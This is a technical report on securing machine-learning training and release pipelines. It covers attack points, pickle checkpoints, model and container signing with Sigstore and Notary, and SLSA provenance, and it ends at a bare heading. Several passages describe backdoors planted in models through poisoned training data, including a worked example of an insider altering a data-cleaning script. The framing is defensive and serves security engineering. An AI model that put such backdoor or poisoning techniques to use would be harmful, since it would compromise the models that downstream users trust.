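# Securing machine-learning training and release pipelines: review, provenance, ephemeral runners, signing, isolation and drift detection

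## How machine-learning pipelines work and where they can be compromised

A machine-learning pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that turns code and data into a trained model or a released software package. Pipelines also produce ordinary software. When a developer changes the source code, a server builds and tests the program, then uploads the result to where users get it. Teams that train models use most of the same machinery and add datasets, clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and very large files of model weights.

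Users of a package or model rarely check how it was made. They trust that anything in the official location came from the official process, so someone who controls that process can reach all of them without breaking into their machines. The best-known case is SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Intruders got into its build system, and its own updates then carried a backdoor to thousands of companies and the US government (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Google white paper, 2024).

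### A small fine-tuning pipeline

Suppose a team of five wants a language model that answers customers' questions about their company's products. Training one from scratch costs too much, so the team starts from an open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download. They then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on thousands of the company's support conversations. They run this training on a shared GPU cluster, where a program called Slurm queues everyone's jobs, and keep the results in cloud storage. This set-up resembles one that Cesarano and Monperrus sketch in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026).

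The pipeline first fetches the training code from GitHub, the conversations from the company's storage, and the base weights from Hugging Face, the largest public host of models. It also installs software that other people wrote, above all PyTorch, the framework that does the arithmetic of training. Hugging Face is a registry, a server from which people and programs download artifacts, and so is PyPI, the usual source of Python packages. An artifact is any output of a pipeline, such as a package, a dataset or a file of weights, so most of what the team fetches was produced by other people's pipelines.

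The training job runs next. It occupies eight GPUs for two days and saves the current weights to a file, called a checkpoint, every few hours. The pipeline then evaluates the last checkpoint on a set of test questions and stops if the score is too low. If the model passes, the pipeline converts the checkpoint from the training format to one that suits the serving software, perhaps rounding the weights so that they take less memory. It packages the converted weights in a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. It publishes the image to the company's container registry, and the weights to Hugging Face for partner firms. Finally, it deploys the image, so that the company's servers run the new version.

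The team keeps the whole sequence of commands in a file next to the training code, under the same version control, a practice called pipeline as code. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, such a file is called a workflow. Version control records every change to the pipeline, and a colleague can read the change before it takes effect. The machine that executes the steps is called a runner. Here the short steps run on machines rented from GitHub, and the training job runs on the company's cluster.

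Even this small pipeline needs at least five credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that their holder may do something. They allow the pipeline to read the conversations, submit jobs to the cluster, write to the container registry, upload to Hugging Face and change what the servers run. Finally, the team records a digest of the base weights, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if any byte of the file changes. A version name is less reliable because whoever controls it can often point it at different contents.

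### Where an attacker or insider can act

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how trustworthy the record of a build is. Its specification includes a table of threats, most of them illustrated by a real case. Chaudhuri and colleagues cover the same subject for models, treating a training run as a build whose ingredients include the dataset and the machine-learning framework. Applied to the example, the two analyses give eight points of attack.

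1. Source code. Someone with write access, or with the stolen account of someone who has it, alters the training script or the code that cleans the data. SLSA's case is a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, whose change to the code redirected funds to the contractor.
2. Pipeline definition. An edit to the workflow file can add a step, swap the source of the data or send credentials elsewhere, while the training code stays exactly as everyone remembers it.
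3. Third-party components, meaning packages, base container images, ready-made workflow steps, outside data and the base weights themselves. The team can't read them all. Cesarano and Monperrus took 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system and counted 11,508 packages behind them, about 392 million lines of code.
4. The runner. Malicious code on this machine can change whatever the machine builds. If the machine outlives the job, the code can wait there for the next one.
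5. Shared caches. Pipelines save time by reusing files from earlier runs. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests*, a build-tool maker's advisory on its own product, describes how an outside contributor's run could write to a cache that trusted runs later read. Security engineers call this cache poisoning.
6. Stored credentials. A thief who has the upload token needs no pipeline at all. At Codecov, a maker of testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users downloaded the real one.
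7. The registry. An attacker can replace a published file or offer a lookalike. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a popular model, altered to spread misinformation, went up under a legitimate-looking name. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, count such substitution among the main risks of open models.
8. Deployment. A routing rule decides which version of a model answers customers. Whoever edits the rule can send them to a different model without touching any artifact.

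Real attacks tend to combine several of these. For example, a malicious package runs on the runner, reads the credentials there and uses them to publish to a registry. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that in AI work a single automation system may build container images, publish packages, export checkpoints and deploy services, so one break-in exposes all of these functions. Even a runner with no stored passwords can be useful to an attacker. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software firm Coder argues that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself a credential".

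An insider doesn't need to break in, because the job already comes with access to the code, the workflow file or the servers. Google built Binary Authorization for Borg, its internal system of release checks, with insiders in mind, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. The same checks also cover an outsider who has taken over an employee's workstation, because actions taken with that employee's privileges look the same in the pipeline whoever performs them.

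### What differs from ordinary software

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, such as scripts and container images, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour is encoded in their weights. A reviewer can read the lines that changed between two versions of a script, but fine-tuning may change nearly every number in a checkpoint, and a reader can't interpret any of those changes. Testing helps only in part, because the evaluate step tries a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, will pass unless that input is among the test questions. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few poisoned training examples may be enough to plant one. Reviewing the data instead is rarely feasible. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that datasets are huge, change often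 and have much weaker version control than code.

If an ordinary software build is reproducible, an outsider can detect tampering by rebuilding it from the same source and comparing digests. Doing this for a model means paying to train it twice, and rounding usually makes the second result differ from the first even when no one has tampered with either. The order in which numbers are added affects how they are rounded. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, in an order that depends on the hardware, and the tiny differences grow over the course of training. In April 2026 Cesarano and Monperrus concluded that no independent party could detect tampering with a model by retraining it and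 comparing digests.

This has begun to change. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with a fixed order for every sum, every batch of data and every exchange between machines. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of processor, and get the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine remains infeasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. Training ran about five times slower than optimized PyTorch on six machines, and nearly seven times slower on one. Newer methods seem to slow training less. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training across AMD and NVIDIA chips, often faster than training in the usual 16-bit format. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as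 deterministic from end to end.

The example team cannot replay its training exactly by default. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, so a partner firm with different hardware could not use it to check the published weights. Even an exact replay proves only that the declared recipe produced the model, not that the recipe or its data were good.

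Training jobs are also long and run alongside other people's jobs. The example job spends two days on a shared cluster, whereas an ordinary build may finish in minutes on a temporary machine. Because restarting is expensive, many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a run already under way, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call "sideloading". They add that training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central script, and that its specialized hardware makes it harder to isolate. These conditions make it hard to get a complete record of what went into the model, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can reconstruct one afterwards by running the job again.

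The last difference is that loading a checkpoint can run code, because many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import and call Python functions, so a malicious checkpoint can take over the machine that loads it. In the example, this could happen at the fetch step, with someone else's weights, or at the convert step, which loads a checkpoint to rewrite it. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid this problem because they hold only data.

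*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 9.3% still relied on pickle, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Scanning the files before loading them is an imperfect defense. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, and another scanner, ModelScan, missed every sample of one type of attack the researchers had found. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark, with false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. A stricter option is a loader that permits only approved functions, but the one presented in *PickleBall* (2025) blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its makers' tests. *PickleBall* also notes that publishers who convert their models to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the danger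 can remain.

### Six defences

Dhandapani (2025), in *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines*, classifies security controls as preventive, detective or corrective. For pipelines, it is more useful to classify them by whether they prevent a compromise, limit the damage or reveal what happened.

- Mandatory review of pipeline changes prevents one person, or one stolen account, from altering the pipeline alone, because somebody else has to approve the change first.
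- SLSA build provenance reveals an artifact that came from outside the approved process, since the build platform signs a record of the source, builder and parameters behind everything it produces.
- Ephemeral runners with minimal credentials limit a compromise: each machine exists for one job, holds only the permissions that job needs, and then disappears.
- Signing of models and container images reveals any change made to a file after its publisher signed it.
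- Isolation between steps limits how far an intruder gets, because a captured step can't read another step's secrets or alter its inputs except through declared outputs.
- Drift detection reveals a difference between the approved definition of a pipeline or artifact and what is actually running or published.

Provenance and signatures can prevent attacks only if a program checks them and rejects whatever fails, for instance just before the example's deploy step. Dhandapani reports that many pipelines skip image signing because teams are unaware of it or find the tools complicated. Drift detection is needed because settings decay over time. The SLSA specification describes access configurations as "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

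### Where the evidence comes from

There are no controlled trials of these defences, and one would be very hard to run. Companies would have to agree to be randomly assigned to go without review or signing. Most would not suffer a pipeline attack during the study, and some that did would not notice.

The nearest substitute is an observational study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025). It scored about 147,000 repositories behind packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, for practices such as code review and pinned dependencies, and used statistical matching to compare similar projects. Projects with higher overall scores tended to have fewer known vulnerabilities and to update dependencies faster. But a count of known vulnerabilities is weak evidence of whether anyone hijacked the pipeline. Projects with more code review had more known vulnerabilities,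 possibly because reviewers find more. Zahan and Williams acknowledge that careful projects may differ from careless ones in ways the study could not measure. The study excluded signing because the scoring tool had no usable result for it in 97.7% of repositories.

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses 106 reports on three attacks, including SolarWinds, to match the attackers' techniques to 73 recommended security tasks. The study relied on published reports because victims were swamped with requests and some of the attackers worked for governments. In that mapping, only 27 of the 73 tasks countered techniques from all three attacks, and an organization that had adopted all 73 would still have been exposed. A single incident can prove that an attacker can get past a given control, but whether a missing control would have stopped an attack can only be inferred, and attacks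 that a control blocked are seldom reported.

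## Signing models and container images with Sigstore and Notary

The example team recorded a digest of the base weights it downloaded. That digest will expose any later change to the file, but it can't show that the team downloaded the right file. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives this limit as the answer to people who ask what a signature adds when the registry's connection is encrypted and every download already has a digest. If an attacker swapped the weights before the team recorded the digest, the digest matches the attacker's file.

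A signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer uses the private key to create a signature from the file's digest. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that the file hasn't changed since. This check works however the file was delivered. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* gives this as the main reason for signing even when registries are secure, because software also reaches users through mirrors, proxies, re-hosted copies and offline transfers.

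### Signing a model step by step

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool is needed because the people who deploy a model are usually not the people who trained it, and nothing on a public hub shows that an uploaded model matches what came out of training.

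A model is normally a folder. Suppose the example team's folder contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's shape, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The tool signs the files in four steps.

1. It computes a digest of each file, by default with SHA-256, a standard function that turns input of any length into 64 characters.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of the file names with their digests, in a fixed layout so that the same files always give the same manifest.
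3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them in one small file, the signature bundle, which sits beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

A partner firm that downloads the folder reverses the process. Its copy of the tool checks the signature on the manifest, computes fresh digests from the files on disk and compares the two lists. If one byte of the weights changed on the way, the comparison looks like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

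| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5d0c… | 5d0c… |
| tokenizer.json | 81fa… | 81fa… |
| model.safetensors | c37e… | 09b4… |

If a model's weights fail verification, the whole model fails. Even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

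An attacker could also edit the manifest to list the new digest, but then the signature would no longer match. If the attacker signs the edited manifest with their own key, the signature is mathematically valid, so the partner has to know whose signature to expect. The simplest attack is to delete the bundle, which works against anyone who accepts unsigned models.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the tool on one of IBM's Granite models. When the configuration file is deleted after signing, verification fails with "Signature mismatch". Red Hat also explains why the tool signs one list covering all the model's files. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still pass. If the publisher signed the folder as a single block, a user who needed one file would have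 to download them all.

The list also saves time, because a computer can hash several files at once. One model in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131 GB. At one gigabyte a second per processor core, hashing it would take over two minutes on one core and about 16 seconds on eight, if the disk kept up. For extremely large models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests hashing portions of each file separately.

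### Sigstore's keyless signing

Whoever steals a private key can sign as its owner until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by replacing the long-lived key with one that exists for a few minutes and is tied to a verified identity. People call this "keyless" signing. The example team's release workflow would sign the model as follows.

1. The run asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the repository and the workflow.
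2. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. A certificate authority is an organization that vouches for who holds which key.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to that workflow. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
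5. The tool records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that only ever grows. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The tool puts the certificate and the proof into the bundle.

Rekor's log is a tree of digests. Rekor hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only the top digest remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies only the neighbouring digest at each level, which is about 30 digests for a billion entries. If anyone later altered an entry, the top digest would no longer match the copies that other people had kept.

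A partner can check the bundle years later. The tool confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature fits the manifest, that the signing happened within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that the files match their digests. Skipping any of these checks creates a vulnerability. According to *CVE-2026-48791 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java client stopped checking the signing time, and the next version restored the check. Chainguard, a software security company, reported a more serious flaw on November 22, 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers shipped fixes the same day. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key. Combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, this let a thief with one stolen identity token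 keep signing indefinitely.

The user has to supply the expected identity. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), a survey of 28 registries and similar services, points out that GitHub's and PyPI's verification tools require the user to name the repository. Even a correct name can mislead if someone else takes it over. npm's trusted publishing, which lets a workflow upload with its identity token instead of a password, used to identify a repository by its name and ignore the permanent number that GitHub also puts in the token. When a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, anyone could register the old name and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that releases made this way carried a valid signed build record, which named the attacker's repository. GitHub, which owns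 npm, has since changed the system, but nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before then.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that the public log also stops a rogue insider from quietly releasing models under the company's name, because the company can see every signature made with its identities. This only works if someone monitors the log. The log also exposes information that some teams would prefer to keep private, such as the email address of a person who signs by hand. For private repositories, GitHub runs a separate Sigstore service with no public log, so teams that use it don't get a public record of their signatures.

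### Notary, old and new

Container images had a signing system ten years before models did. Docker Content Trust, introduced in 2015, was built on a server program called Notary. An image's tags are movable labels such as "latest". A publisher used long-lived keys to sign a list that matched each tag to a digest. A Docker client with the feature switched on looked up the tag in the signed list and fetched only the image with that digest. The list expired, so an attacker couldn't keep serving an old one indefinitely.

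Docker (2026) estimates that Docker Content Trust, its Notary-based signing service, is used for under 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub, the largest public container registry. It will shut the service down on December 8, 2026. Docker (2025) warned that the oldest signing certificates for its official images would start to expire in August 2025 and that its client never refreshed its saved copies. Downloads would then fail only for users who checked signatures, and Docker's workaround was to turn off checking.

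The current Notary Project shares little with the old system except the name. Its command-line tool, Notation, signs an image's digest with a key whose certificate comes from a certificate authority, often the company's own, and stores the signature in the registry next to the image. The user writes a trust policy file that specifies which registries it covers, which authorities and named signers to accept, and how strict to be. At the strictest level, Notation rejects an image if any check fails. At the "audit" level, it still requires the image to be intact but only logs an untrusted signer. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for images, also signs digests.

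Unlike the old tag list, signing digests does not protect against rollback to an outdated image. An image with a known security hole keeps its valid signature, so it will still pass the check if an attacker moves the "latest" tag back to it.

| | Sigstore, keyless | Docker Content Trust | Notary Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds keys | The signer, for minutes | The publisher, for years | The publisher or its key service, for as long as the certificate lasts |
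| Public log | Yes, in the public service | No | No |
| Offline use | Checking works from a saved bundle, but signing needs a connection | Depends on the Notary server | Signing and checking can both stay inside a closed network |
| Revocation | None; users stop trusting an identity or block a digest | The publisher withdraws the signature from a tag | The authority revokes the certificate, and each client must find out |
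| Late 2026 | npm, PyPI and GitHub build on it | Closing | Microsoft recommends it for Azure's registry, which drops Content Trust in 2028 |

CoSAI advises against Notary for large models because it scales poorly and is built for use with Docker-style tools. The example team would probably use model-signing for the weights on Hugging Face, and either Cosign or Notation for the container image. Model-signing doesn't require the public Sigstore service. Its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also covers signing with ordinary keys, certificates and keys that never leave a hardware device.

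Long-lived certificates cause the most trouble when they have to be revoked. In 2026 an attacker tricked support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and obtained genuine code-signing certificates in its customers' names, which criminals used to sign malware. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it linked to the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026). That October another authority, eMudhra, was found to have issued eight intermediate certificates, two of them for code signing, whose private keys were numbers between 0 and 255. Browsers, operating systems, programming languages and routers all needed an update before they would reject the certificates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*.

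OpenAI had a similar but smaller scare on March 31, 2026, when the workflow that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular code library. Techzine's *OpenAI replaces certificates following Axios incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the certificates had probably not been stolen but replaced them anyway, so Mac users had to update their apps. A keyless workflow would have had no long-lived certificate to steal, but malicious code inside it could still have signed something during the run, and Sigstore has no way to revoke that signature.

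### Where the check has to happen

Maruseac and colleagues want users to verify a model's signature when the model arrives at a hub, when someone picks it for deployment and when it becomes the input to another training run. CoSAI adds that the check should happen as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before the file is loaded into memory. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to replace the file between the check and its use. A recent bug in APT, Debian's package manager, let an attacker on the network do this to a package under certain conditions, as Nesbitt notes in a November 2026 news roundup. The research system *Sentry* (2025) tries to close this gap for models and datasets by authenticating them on the fly.

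The natural place to check a container image's signature is the cluster that runs it. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, software that starts and stops them across many machines. Before starting a container, Kubernetes can pass the request to an admission controller, a program that can refuse it. Docker names Kyverno for checking Cosign signatures, and Ratify with Gatekeeper for checking Notation signatures. The example team might allow only images signed by its own release workflow. Someone who stole the registry password could then upload a doctored image, but the cluster would refuse to start it. The controller should also replace the image's tag with the digest it has just checked, because otherwise the tag could be moved to a different image before the container starts.

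This rule protects the weights only because the team packs them inside the image. Many serving programs download the weights from a hub after they start, and a signature on the image doesn't cover those files. When Red Hat wrote about model-signing in April 2025, it listed checking models at admission as something it hoped to see. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates such a check. Everything enters a network with no internet connection as a single signed file, and the cluster reads an inventory of the model's components before admitting the model. In the demonstration, the cluster rejects a correctly signed model because of its licence.

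### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and marks them with a badge. OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for authors, but a signature made at upload can't show whether someone altered the model after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication.

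Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, noted that it was unclear how common signing was in public registries and whether publishers did it properly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) still described many model repositories as offering limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Cisco's toolkit compares the weights of two models to assess whether they share an origin. This can expose a publisher who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch, but it doesn't show whether someone has tampered with a particular copy.

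CoSAI's paper overstates the protection when it says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. The hub can strip the signature and serve an altered model to any user who doesn't require a signature, and very few users can require one on a hub where most models are unsigned.

For ordinary packages, the gap between signing and checking can be wide. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install packages, for the security firm Trail of Bits. Ryan placed a proxy between each package manager and its registry, used it to insert malicious code into genuine popular packages, and checked whether a sample project ran the code. This simulates an attacker who controls a registry's public servers but not its private signing keys. Ryan used default settings and tested each package manager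 with and without a lockfile, which records the exact versions a project uses and often their digests.

Only two programs, Go's package manager and vcpkg (for C and C++), verified every download. Nine more, including npm and the Python installer uv, did so if the project had a lockfile. Five others, including pip and Conda, which many machine-learning teams use to install PyTorch, needed a lockfile and extra steps. The remaining nine either had no suitable lockfile or didn't verify downloads even with a lockfile and extra steps. Only Go checked signatures by default. Six programs could check them after extra configuration, nine had missing or incomplete verification, and nine had no signatures to check.

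Nesbitt's October 2026 survey looks at the same problem from the registries' side. Nine of the 28 services offer attestations, signed statements about how an artifact came to be, though two of the nine do so only for some artifacts. No client checks them by default. Among the services the survey covers are these:

| Service | What it offers | What its usual client checks by default |
|---|---|---|
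| PyPI | Attestations of who uploaded a file | No attestations; there is a separate tool |
| npm | Registry signatures, plus attestations for some packages | Neither; there is a separate command |
| Maven Central (Java) | Mandatory signatures, optional Sigstore files | Neither; signatures need a plug-in |
| conda-forge | Neither | Digests from an unsigned index |
| Docker Hub | Content Trust until December 8; attestations on Docker's hardened images | Neither |
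| NuGet (.NET) | Registry signatures, optional author signatures | Signatures, on Windows and Linux |
| Go | A signed public log of digests | The log |

The two studies differ on NuGet, which Ryan lists as needing configuration. The client may check signatures when they are present without requiring them, which would explain both results.

Default checking is possible. Go has done it since 2019, and Linux distributions such as Debian have signed their packages for decades. The problem is simpler for Go and Debian than for PyPI or Hugging Face. Debian builds its packages and signs them with its own key, while Go's log only has to give everyone the same digest for a given version. PyPI and Hugging Face accept uploads from anyone with an account, so a client that required signatures would need a record of the right signer for every project.

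### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true, so a publisher can sign a false score. CoSAI says users should trust a signer less after catching a false claim, but this doesn't help until someone catches one.

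Google (2025) says signing protects users if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an intruder alters the weights before the signing step, or poisoned training data plants a backdoor in them, the pipeline signs the compromised weights. Red Hat lists poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing helps only against changes made after the signature. HiddenLayer, which sells model scanners, says SolarWinds' backdoored libraries went unnoticed for months partly because they carried a valid signature. The malicious LiteLLM container images of 2026 were also signed.

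An intruder can also produce a valid signature by using a genuine signer's account. On September 9, 2026, an intruder used an npm package maintainer's account for 105 minutes, edited the release workflow and published a malicious version through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security firm CloudSEK as saying that the release's valid attestation shows "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". A user who had checked the signature, the log and the expected repository would still have installed the package.

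## SLSA provenance for a trained model

The signature on the example team's model would look the same whether the weights came from the reviewed training job or from an employee's laptop. Provenance records where the weights came from, and SLSA defines the fields of that record and grades how hard the record is to fake.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, dates from November 2025. Its main addition to the older Build track is a Source track, which covers the handling of source code (SLSA, 2025). Each track has its own levels, which describe only how far a user can trust the evidence about an artifact. A model at the highest level can therefore still be badly trained or come from a malicious publisher.

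### The Build levels

The levels of SLSA's *Build* track are cumulative.

| Level | What it adds | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The producer builds in a consistent way, and the platform automatically records who built the artifact, by what process and from what main input | Mistakes, such as releasing a build of code that isn't in the official repository |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record itself, and users check that it is authentic | Changes to the artifact or the record after the build |
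| 3 | The platform prevents runs from influencing one another, even within one project, and keeps its signing key away from the steps that users write | Changes during the build, by another run or by someone with stolen credentials |

At Level 1 the record may be unsigned, so an attacker who replaces the example team's weights can write a new record to match. At Level 2 the attacker can't sign a new record in the platform's name, and the digest in the old record doesn't match the new weights. That leaves attacking the build, which "may be easy to perform", according to the specification.

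SLSA Level 3 addresses attacks in which one build tampers with another. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes a platform that runs all of a project's builds on one machine under one user account. A malicious build waits for a legitimate one and swaps its source files. The platform then signs a record that lists the clean source, although the artifact contains the attacker's code. Starting every build in a fresh virtual machine prevents this. Level 3 also requires separate caches to prevent cache poisoning.

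In a May 2026 post, SLSA's maintainers say the top two levels differ in whom users must trust. At Level 2, users trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at Level 3 they trust the platform. GitHub's route to Level 3 requires developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users must trust whoever controls it. The maintainers wrote the post because attackers had published malicious packages with valid provenance, which several reports wrongly described as Level 3.

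No SLSA Build level protects against a malicious administrator of the build platform, so users have to decide which platforms to trust. A draft SLSA track for build environments would let them check the machine image and the computer used for a build.

### The Source levels

Build provenance can show which commit a model came from, but not whether anyone reviewed that commit. SLSA's *Source* track covers the steps before the build in four levels.

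1. The team keeps its source in a version control system.
2. Nobody can rewrite the history of a branch, and the hosting system issues a record for each new version of who made it, when, and which rules applied.
3. The system continuously enforces the team's own rules, such as passing tests, on the branches that matter.
4. Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. If the author edits the change during review, they have to agree to the edited version too.

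Level 4 requires review of everything on the protected branch, including the cleaning script and the workflow file. If the team switches a rule off, even briefly, it can claim that rule only for versions made after the rule came back on.

SLSA's source track has two weaknesses that matter for machine learning. First, a team may permanently exempt trusted robots from review. One of the specification's examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, so a new release of a training library could reach the main branch without human review. Second, the hosting system must show reviewers a readable comparison of changes to plain text, but the specification only recommends this for other formats. Two people could therefore approve a new binary dataset that neither can read.

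### A record for the example model

The team trains on the company's own cluster, where GitHub can't observe the job. Suppose the company therefore sets up a small training service. An engineer gives it a repository, a branch and the name of a configuration file. The service fetches the code itself, submits the job to Slurm, and signs the record with a key that training jobs can't reach. In the field names of SLSA's provenance format, the record of the two-day run might look like this (the values are invented and the digests shortened):

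| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| subject | support-model, digest a41f… |
| builder.id | the company's training service |
| buildType | fine-tuning from a configuration file, version 1 |
| externalParameters | repository: company/support-model; branch: main; configuration: train.yaml |
| resolvedDependencies: source | company/support-model, commit 3e9b… |
| resolvedDependencies: base weights | digest 77d0… |
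| resolvedDependencies: conversations | snapshot of November 1, digest e2c8… |
| resolvedDependencies: container image with PyTorch | digest 19fa… |
| metadata | run 4127, started November 2 at 18:04, finished November 4 at 18:51 |

The subject is the artifact, and its digest here can be that of the model's signed manifest.

External parameters are whatever the person who starts the run can set. The specification treats them as untrusted, so a verifier has to check them, and at Level 3 the list must be complete. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data aren't on the list because they are set in train.yaml, whose contents are fixed by the commit, an arrangement the specification recommends. If engineers typed these settings on the command line, every run would have different external parameters and nobody would know in advance which values were right. The platform may also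 record internal parameters, such as which machines Slurm chose, but users needn't check them because they already trust the platform.

### Accepting one model and rejecting another

The verification guide for SLSA's *Build* track starts from the point that provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. The program that inspects it could run at the partner firm, in the registry, or on the cluster just before the model starts. For the example model, its policy might be:

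1. The signature on the record belongs to the company's training service.
2. The subject's digest matches the files at hand.
3. The build type is the expected one, and the external parameters are exactly the official repository, the main branch and train.yaml. An unfamiliar parameter means rejection.
4. The base weights have the digest that the team recorded when it chose them, and the conversations come from an approved snapshot.

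The fourth rule goes beyond what the guide requires, since it treats checks on dependencies as optional.

Suppose an employee copies the repository to a personal account, changes the cleaning script to plant a backdoor, and uses the same training service to train a model from the copy. The employee then uploads the result as the next version of the support model.

| Check | Policy | Official model | Employee's model |
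|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Training service | Valid | Valid |
| Digest matches the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repository | company/support-model | company/support-model | employee/support-model |
| Branch | main | main | main |
| Configuration | train.yaml | train.yaml | train.yaml |
| Result | | Accept | Reject |

The training service built the employee's model and described it truthfully in the provenance record, so a program that checked only for valid provenance would accept the model. The record is signed, so the employee can't edit it unnoticed, and deleting it works only if the verifier doesn't require provenance.

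The employee has better options if the surrounding controls are weak. They could change the policy itself, so SLSA's threat list recommends that two people approve any change to it. They could also put the altered cleaning script into the official repository, and every check in the table would then pass. The policy would also have to require Source Level 4 to stop that.

A partner firm needs to know which values to expect in the provenance. It can accept the values in the first version it sees and raise an alarm when a later record differs, or the company can send it the values over an authenticated channel. The Go programming language avoids the problem because a package's name is the location of its repository.

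The record above covers only the checkpoint. The convert step produces a new file with a new digest, and packaging produces a container image, so each needs its own record that lists the previous output as an input. A verifier would have to follow three records to get from a running container back to the training job. It could then try to trace the base weights, but if their publisher issued no provenance, it would find only a digest. Missing provenance for the base weights doesn't lower the fine-tuned model's SLSA level, because a level covers a single build. The SLSA specification explains that if levels depended on inputs, nobody could reach a level until every earlier supplier had reached it.

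### From Google's servers to other people's models

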